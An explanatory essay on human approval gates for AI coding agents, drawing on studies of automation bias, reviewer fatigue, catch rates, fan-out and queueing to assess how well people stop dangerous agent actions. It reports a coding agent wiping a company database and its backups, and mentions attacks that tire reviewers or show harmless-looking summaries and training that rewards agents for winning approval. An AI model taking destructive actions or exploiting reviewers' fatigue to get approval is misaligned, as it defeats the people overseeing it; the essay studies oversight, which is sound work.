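In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to each fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the automation's proposed action or intervene.

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) describe conflicts in the clearance itself, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the clearance was fine, but the automation did either less or more than the pilot expected when carrying it out.

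Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so consented to actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and most often missed cases in which it did more than they expected. In one such case, described by Olson, a pilot enters a new landing runway and the flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, because its designers assumed a new approach would need different ones. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to keep to those limits. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't check for it. The coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database was similar, since the same call also wiped the backups.

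Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page showing evidence of one error still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. When the system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots were less likely to notice that one called for an impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some pilots reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot they wrongly thought was faulty.

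*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that pilots' low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection, as did their high trust in air traffic control.

The experiment shows that trained professionals will consent to actions whose effects they have misunderstood. All the pilots worked under management by consent, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more conflicts under management by exception.

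### Following a machine against the evidence

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested eighty students on a simulated flying task that included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Half had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond, and half had no aid. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

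The aid occasionally failed to announce an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

An engineer at an approval gate can make either error, by following a bad recommendation or by assuming an action is safe because no warning appeared.

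### Several causes of the same mistake

Suppose the engineer's screen shows the agent's claim that the 14 snapshots are redundant, along with an upgrade log that casts doubt on it. If she reads both and accepts the claim, the cause is probably automation bias, meaning that she gave too much weight to the machine's recommendation despite the evidence against it.

Complacent reviewers fail to check proposals. After 50 good proposals in a row, a reviewer may not open the agent's log at all. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

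She may also have lost situation awareness, meaning her knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. If the agent has managed the backups for six months, she may no longer remember the faulty upgrade or know which snapshots matter. She could then read the whole screen carefully and still miss the problem. The pilots who suspected their autopilot had similarly lost track of their altitude.

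Approval fatigue depends on the number of requests, so even an agent that often makes mistakes can cause it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that fatigue can set in long before anything visibly fails. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

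These problems need different remedies. Sending the engineer fewer proposals would reduce her fatigue, but it wouldn't restore her knowledge of the backups.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The test Willison described was Anthropic's own. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied.

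Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
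| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human testers caught 13.6% of the bad commands, and the automatic reviewer caught 89.0%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the automatic reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

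The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would have been at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and several interviewees paid less attention when the agent was confined to a controlled environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. An engineer reviewing real proposals may have to spot something much less obvious, such as one irreplaceable snapshot in a list of 14.

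Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that the automatic reviewer would become the default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the human testers or the automatic reviewer, and a reviewer that refused every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. These limitations weaken the comparison between the two more than they weaken the human catch rate. Even if real stakes had tripled that rate, the testers would still have approved more than half of the dangerous commands.

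In the hypothetical week described earlier, with 200 proposals, four of them dangerous, an engineer who caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop about one every two weeks. At a minute per proposal, she would spend about six hours reviewing for each dangerous action she stopped, compared with 67 minutes if she caught 75%. If she still caught 13.6% while spending only ten seconds per proposal, she would spend about an hour for each one stopped. Careless review can therefore look like a reasonable use of her time, even though about 3.5 of the four dangerous actions would go ahead each week.

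### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of prompts if 1% were dangerous.

Suppose a share *p* of prompts is dangerous. The reviewer has a catch rate of *c* and also refuses a share *f* of the harmless prompts. The total share refused is

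refusals = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts when 1% are dangerous could be catching every dangerous action and refusing about 2% of the harmless ones, or catching none and refusing about 3% of the harmless ones. Her approval rate is 97% in both cases.

A reviewer's refusal rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate when dangerous prompts are common. If 6% of prompts were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only 3% of all prompts could catch at most half of the dangerous ones. Calculating that limit requires knowing how many prompts were dangerous, which an ordinary approval log doesn't record.

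Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to refuse an agent when they disagree with it. This high rejection rate doesn't mean they are good at spotting dangerous plans, because they can also reject a plan over the order of the work or the choice of method.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would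 do to the files; some involved both. People who have lost files are more likely to file a report, so these figures don't show how often such damage happens.

Developers' own accounts are more favourable. Of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

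### Checking code that looks right

A reviewer can also miss a fault despite making a real effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

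Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results (39%). In 65 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but often the extra work could not have revealed the defect. They tested a risk related to the task's requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35, but they misread the evidence in five of those 35.

One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might have missed it.

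The participants rarely realised they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

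A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

These participants were reviewing finished code and had time to run tests. A person at an approval gate usually has less to examine and less time. The engineer also needs a check aimed at the particular way an action could go wrong. For the snapshots, she should check whether any of the 14 holds records that the other backups lack. Confirming that the command is valid and the files are old would not answer that question, and would be like rerunning the supplied example.

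### Why rare dangers get through

People tend to miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare. A simple model shows how this can happen even if a reviewer reads every proposal with the same care. Suppose her suspicion of a proposal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for harmless proposals and 2 for dangerous ones. She refuses a proposal when her suspicion exceeds a cutoff.

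A low cutoff makes her refuse too many harmless proposals, and a high one lets through too many dangerous ones. If a share *p* of proposals is dangerous, and approving a dangerous one is *k* times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best cutoff is

cutoff = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*)/(*kp*)]

The cutoff is the level of suspicion at which approving and refusing have the same expected loss. It rises as dangerous proposals become rarer and falls as missing one does more harm.

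| Share dangerous | Cost of a miss, relative to a false refusal | Cutoff | Dangerous proposals caught | Harmless proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | Ten times as high | 2.1 | 44% | 1.6% |

The reviewer's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones is the same in all three rows, but she needs more evidence before she refuses when danger is rare. A company can partly offset this by making clear that it prefers an unnecessary refusal to a lost database, provided it doesn't then penalise her for slowing the work.

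Real reviewers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from experience. After 50 harmless prompts, they can reasonably conclude that danger is rare. This could explain some of the decline in Anthropic's study, even without fatigue. A break may relieve a reviewer's fatigue, but it won't raise her estimate of *p*.

Rarity also matters when comparing catch rates from different experiments.

| Study | Bad items each person met | Share caught |
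|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 6 of 12 proposals | 76% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 proposals | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silent | 39% |
| Anthropic, human testers | 1 command in a whole session | 14% |

The lowest rate comes from the only study in which bad items were rare. The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and stakes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Silent defects were common, but people missed most of them because they were hard to find. Anthropic's command should have been easy to recognise, so inattention or a high cutoff for rejecting is a more likely explanation for the 14%.

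Tests in which half the proposals are bad are useful for comparing two screens, but they probably overstate how often reviewers would catch a bad proposal with either screen in daily use.

### Whether overseeing erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because a person practises a task less when an agent does it. As her skills and knowledge of the system fade, she becomes less able to recognise a bad action or take over. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared for the rare cases that the machine can't handle.

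Training agents on human approvals may make bad proposals harder to catch. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could reward agents for producing more of them. Agents would then get better at obtaining approval without necessarily proposing better actions.

There is still little evidence that overseeing agents has this effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel distant from the code they must review, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether a person catches fewer bad actions after a year of approving agents' actions.

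Programming skill seems to matter. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others. This is weak evidence that using agents doesn't quickly erode the skills that review requires, since a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

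In Olson's study, pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's errors. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but had not yet gained enough experience to replace it. But he also cites research suggesting that automation can improve a pilot's awareness of the wider situation by freeing attention from the details of flying. The nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment also had better awareness with more automation.

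Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during the work. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise actions well.

One proposed remedy is to have the reviewer record her own view first. The engineer would list the snapshots she thinks are expendable before seeing the agent's list, so the agent's choice could not influence hers. Earlier experiments found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance, but people may dislike systems that do this. Recording a view first also uses up much of the time the agent saved, so it makes sense only for a few irreversible actions.

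Rotation gives each reviewer a rest from approving proposals. If the whole decline in Anthropic's study came from fatigue, fresh reviewers would still have caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, instead of 5%. A new reviewer may also lack context, as Olson says of relief crews on long flights, who have to monitor the results of instructions that somebody else entered. He also cites research showing that a second crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation.

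Regular practice without the agent should help preserve the knowledge that experienced programmers seemed to use. Practice at reviewing may help too. Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects before Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had done, and 51.4% afterward. They did not check more often, but more of their checks revealed the defect. All participants received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

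Companies can create that suspicion deliberately by planting known bad proposals, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Canaries make bad proposals less rare, give reviewers feedback and directly measure the catch rate, which an approval log cannot do. The harness must ensure that a canary can never run. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 canaries has a measured catch rate of 75%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise canaries, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results for surveillance.

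An older suggestion is to make the person carry out the action. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Academies, 1998) advised that when a computer recommends a single decision, the operator should implement it by hand or by voice, to encourage a review of its contents. For an agent, this means moving from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale back to level 4. An engineer who types the names of 14 snapshots has to read each name, though she could avoid this by pasting the agent's command.

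### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or reverse the system's actions. An agent that only clears disk space would not normally count as high-risk.

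The article sets no minimum catch rate and does not require a person to approve every action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that approving every action would be impossible, because one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. An approve button alone is unlikely to be enough. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

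These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

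## How many proposals one reviewer can handle

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the full log took a median of 38.6 seconds per proposal. At that rate, one reviewer can handle at most 93 proposals an hour. The practical limit is lower, because proposals arrive irregularly and a busy reviewer may read them less carefully. Robotics researchers found a similar limit when they tried to work out how many machines one person could supervise.

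### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Their simplest example is a robot that travels in the direction the user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for a new instruction. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long the robot keeps making acceptable progress without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the user needs to get it going again, and most of that is usually thinking. Each robot takes up a share *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the user's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

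fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

An agent behind an approval gate is much like this robot, because it works until the harness holds one of its proposals. If the agent works for ten minutes between proposals and each review takes 38.6 seconds, fan-out is 600/38.6 + 1, or about 16 agents. If each review takes two minutes, fan-out is 6.

If an allow rule lets half of each agent's proposals run without review, the agent's neglect time doubles and the engineer could supervise about 32 agents. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Slowing a robot down lets the user ignore it for longer, but the robot gets less done. A more capable robot may work alone for longer but need such elaborate instructions that it takes more of the user's time overall. Similarly, an agent that works for an hour and then submits a 60-step plan may take longer to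 review than one that asks about each risky step.

A more serious flaw for approval gates is that the formula ignores whether the reviewer's answers are right. An engineer who approves everything after a five-second glance has a fan-out of 121, so careless approval looks like a sevenfold gain in capacity.

Fan-out estimates also tend to be too high. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace the problem to neglect time, which mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long its user thinks it can. They modelled the two separately and tested their model in a study, where the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out. The further the user's estimate is from the robot's ability, the further fan-out falls below its potential. For example, if agents can work alone for ten minutes but an engineer checks each one every two minutes, the simple formula gives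 a fan-out of about four agents instead of 16.

The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* adds that the older models assume a person deals with one machine at a time. An engineer who approves the same log clean-up on ten servers with one decision can run more agents than the formula predicts, although a mistake would affect all ten servers.

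### Time spent waiting

The basic formula also assumes that the user turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (*WT*) to the formula for drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs):

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A drone may wait because its operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with some military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission. Participants used one of four displays: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods, or a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

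Queuing delays averaged 35 seconds, while delays the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it. Including these delays lowered the estimated capacity under high workload by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, and by 36% even with automatic firing.

The recommendations caused particular trouble under high workload. Participants who received them kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted busy periods and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the result suggests that a feature meant to help reviewers on an approval screen can distract them from the next decision.

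If each agent in the earlier example waits four minutes before the engineer notices its proposal, fan-out drops from about 16 to 3 under Cummings and Mitchell's formula. Counting the wait this way makes sense when delay does harm, as it would for a drone heading into danger or an agent trying to cut off an intruder, but it is too strict for a snapshot deletion that can safely wait until Monday.

### Why the queue grows so quickly

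Waiting time rises steeply as a reviewer approaches her limit. A standard queueing model shows why. Suppose proposals reach one reviewer randomly and independently, and her review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Let *s* be the average review time and ρ the share of her time spent reviewing, which is the arrival rate multiplied by *s*.

A new proposal finds an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one she is reading. Each needs *s* more on average. This is true even of the one she has already started, because with exponential review times the time already spent tells us nothing about the time left. The average wait before she starts on the new proposal is therefore

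mean wait = *s*ρ/(1 − ρ)

With an average review time of 38.6 seconds, the model gives these results.

| Proposals per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% | 18 seconds | 0.2 |
| 60 | 64% | 70 seconds | 1.2 |
| 75 | 80% | 2.6 minutes | 3.3 |
| 90 | 96.5% | 18 minutes | 27 |

Raising the rate from 60 to 90 proposals an hour makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Above 93 an hour, the reviewer can never catch up.

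When a reviewer is near the limit, slightly faster reviews can greatly shorten the wait. At 90 proposals an hour, switching to Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, with its median time of 33.2 seconds, would cut the average wait from 18 minutes to less than three. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue instead would cut it to about 12 seconds, but each reviewer would be reviewing only 48% of the time.

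The table probably understates the waits, because 38.6 seconds was the median review time and the formula requires the mean. A few long reviews pull the mean above the median. If review times really were exponential, a median of 38.6 seconds would imply a mean of about 56. At 60 proposals an hour, the average wait would then be 12 minutes instead of 70 seconds, and the reviewer could not keep up with 90 an hour. Proposals that arrive in bursts, such as when a network fault affects every agent at once, would also lengthen the wait.

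The model also assumes that a backlog doesn't slow the arrival of new proposals. That is roughly right for agents that do other work while they wait. Fifteen such agents, each sending a proposal every ten minutes, produce the 90 an hour in the last row. Agents that stop until they get an answer can't send more proposals in the meantime, which limits the queue. If 15 agents stopped this way and worked for an average of ten minutes between proposals, the average wait would be only about 83 seconds, but each agent would spend about a sixth of its time waiting or under review. Letting agents continue gets more work done but can overload the reviewer.

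A reviewer shouldn't plan to be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, a reviewer who does nothing else could handle about 65 proposals an hour if the mean review time is 38.6 seconds, or about 45 if it is 56 seconds. An engineer reviewing 60 an hour at 38.6 seconds each would have 21 minutes left for her own work, in gaps that average one minute.

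### Consent or a veto for several drones

Replacing consent with a veto could shorten the queue, since the automation no longer has to wait for each answer. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested this in 2002 with simulated drones that searched for targets. They compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with up to four drones per operator, and also varied how reliable the automation's advice was.

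In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report that operators who had to approve each automated solution had the best scores for performance and situation awareness and trusted the system most. When the automation was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones increased, but it improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. Operators who approved each solution also did better than those using manual control, so the automated proposals did help.

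Four drones may be too few to show where consent becomes unmanageable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that requiring consent can overload an operator, who has to take part in every decision. They compared nine studies, most of them on drones, and estimated the level of automation in each. Operators handled four or five drones when they had some help with navigation and had to consent to mission decisions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate the next increase, to between eight and 12 vehicles, with introducing management by exception.

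Their own table suggests a more useful conclusion, that a reviewer can supervise more machines without giving up her veto over the decisions that matter most. The study with the highest number, in which operators controlled 12 Tomahawk missiles, fully automated flying and navigation but still required operators' consent for mission decisions. Letting an AI agent's routine actions bypass the gate while requiring approval for consequential ones follows the same principle.

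The comparison is rough, so the 12-missile result doesn't show that one engineer can supervise 12 agents. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels after the fact, the tasks differed, and the original researchers mostly relied on expert observation to decide whether operators were coping. A missile also flies one way at high speed, which leaves little time to intervene.

Later evidence on requiring consent is mixed. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the participants with automatic firing performed best on several measures, but their drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. During the Iraq war, US Patriot missile systems shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, but the confusing displays and lack of training were also problems. Requiring consent can also lead to mistaken attacks. In another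 drone study, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and attacked more things that weren't targets.

### What more automation does to the operator

If proposals are overwhelming a reviewer, a company might hand more of the work to the agent and expect her job to get easier. Onnasch and colleagues tested that expectation in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubt its relevance to skilled work. Within each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked how people did with each one, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

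| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The clearest result was that more automation improved routine performance, but its effect on workload was mixed. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four. Automation can create work as well as remove it, because somebody has to follow what the machine is doing. A more independent agent therefore won't necessarily leave its reviewer with less to do.

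The trade-off appeared strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The second figure is uncertain because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure.

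An approval gate lies on the riskier side of that line, because the agent chooses the action and the reviewer only accepts or refuses it. Onnasch and colleagues recommend giving people who may have to take over some part in both choosing and carrying out actions. However, we can't use these figures to estimate how many dangerous actions a reviewer will miss, because taking over a failed system is a different task from spotting a bad proposal.

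### Reviewing less to catch more

To connect workload with safety, let *q* be the share of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer, and *h* the share of those that she refuses. She stops *q* × *h* of the danger, so the share that gets through is

1 − *qh*

Sending her more proposals raises *q* but may lower *h*, because she has more to read. Suppose her catch rate is *h*₁ when she reviews everything and *h*₂ when she reviews a selection. The selection is safer if *qh*₂ is greater than *h*₁. For example, if a filter withholds 40% of the dangerous actions from her, her catch rate has to rise by more than two-thirds for the selection to be safer.

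Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A combination of fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk. Actions above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

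where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further review. Reliability is down to 60% by the 45th review and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

Turan moved the cutoff to find the safest share of actions to send.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
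|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing a selection. With a capacity of 25, reviewing everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% when reviewing a selection.

Fatigue alone would not produce this result, because even a late review in Turan's model has a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, while an action that skips review has no chance of being stopped. Withholding proposals at random would therefore let more dangerous actions through. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence and the reviewer had a capacity of 25, about 52% of them would get through if the reviewer saw all 125 actions, and about 59% if the reviewer saw a random 80. Sending fewer proposals helps only if the filter withholds harmless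 ones much more often than dangerous ones, so that the reviewer sees the dangerous ones while still fresh.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve's shape, slope and minimum without fitting them to data from real reviewers, and says that the result follows from the model and is not a finding about people. The formula also has no term for recovery after a break, so a capacity of 25 is not a limit per hour or per day. At 38.6 seconds each, 25 reviews take 16 minutes. The simulation is a good reason to test whether a reviewer is seeing too many proposals, but a company can't use it to set a limit.

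A company could measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes over a shift by planting canaries (proposals known to be bad) at different points, but it would need many of them. With ten early canaries and ten late ones, a fall from eight catches to six could easily be due to chance.

### When fresh reviewers also miss most of the danger

Turan assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, which makes avoiding fatigue look very valuable. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if workload caused the whole drop, reducing it would only bring refusals back to about 17%, which would do little for safety.

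| Dangerous actions that reach the reviewer (*q*) | Catch rate (*h*) | Danger that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 60% | 17% | 90% |
| 100% | 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 76% | 54% |

In the second row, a filter restores the reviewer's catch rate to its early level but fails to send her 40% of the dangerous actions. This is safer than having her review everything and catch 5%, but nine out of ten dangerous actions still go ahead. Even if the filter sent her every dangerous action and kept her fresh, 83% would get through. The last row uses the catch rate from Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, which is probably too high for everyday work, but it shows that recognising danger raises a reviewer's catch rate far more than being rested does.

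Filtering may also help, independently of fatigue, by making dangerous proposals a larger share of what the reviewer reads. In the invented week, dangerous proposals made up 2% of all 200 proposals but 7.5% of the 40 irreversible ones. Under the earlier model of a reviewer's cutoff, weighting both kinds of mistake equally, the catch rate at the best cutoff rises from 17% to 40%. The reviewer would stop about 1.2 dangerous actions a week instead of 0.7, while reading a fifth as many proposals.

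## Letting some actions run without a person

Users often reduce the number of approval requests themselves. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had set up allow rules for shell commands by June 2026, and that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or answered "don't ask again" to a shell command.

Anthropic found that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same permission. With a rule like that, the operations agent could delete the snapshots with two lines of Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule, so the share of users with a rule who had a broad one could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

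*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command that begins with "python" without approval. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

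Anthropic explains the figures by suggesting that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That explanation fits, but Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so new users had to find out about the alternative before they could choose it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

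Interrupting an agent is a weak substitute for an approval gate. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or correct a technical point (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about danger. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which leaves little time for a person to stop it.

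Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The low catch rates in experiments support that conclusion. But the telemetry doesn't measure harm, so it can't show that watching and interrupting is as safe as approving. It better supports requiring approval only for irreversible actions, which would stop few calls, since only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled from its API appeared irreversible. A language model estimated that share by judging each call on its own, and the share will be higher for an agent that manages servers.

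### A veto window, a sandbox or another reviewer

A developer who wants fewer prompts can replace human approval with a veto window, a sandbox or an automatic reviewer. Each alternative loses a different part of what the approval gate provides.

| Substitute | What happens to the 14 snapshots | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | The agent deletes them unless the engineer objects in time | 6 |
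| Sandbox | The agent can delete them only if they are inside the permitted area | 7 or higher inside the sandbox |
| Automatic reviewer | Another model allows or blocks the deletion | 7 or higher if the model allows it, 5 if the question goes to the engineer |

A veto window can require more attention than a gate. If an agent runs 60 commands and announces each one ten seconds ahead, the windows add ten minutes to the task, and the engineer has to watch throughout because she doesn't know which command she will need to veto. Automatic approval with a stop key protects her even less, since the agent doesn't pause between commands. It is closer to level 7 than to level 6.

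Veto windows work better for a few slow decisions. The operations agent could announce on Monday morning that it will delete the snapshots on Tuesday evening, then compress logs while it waits.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach after it starts. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't measure this kind of protection, because it grades who makes a decision, not how much damage a wrong one can do. An agent in a sandbox can work at level 7 without doing harm outside it.

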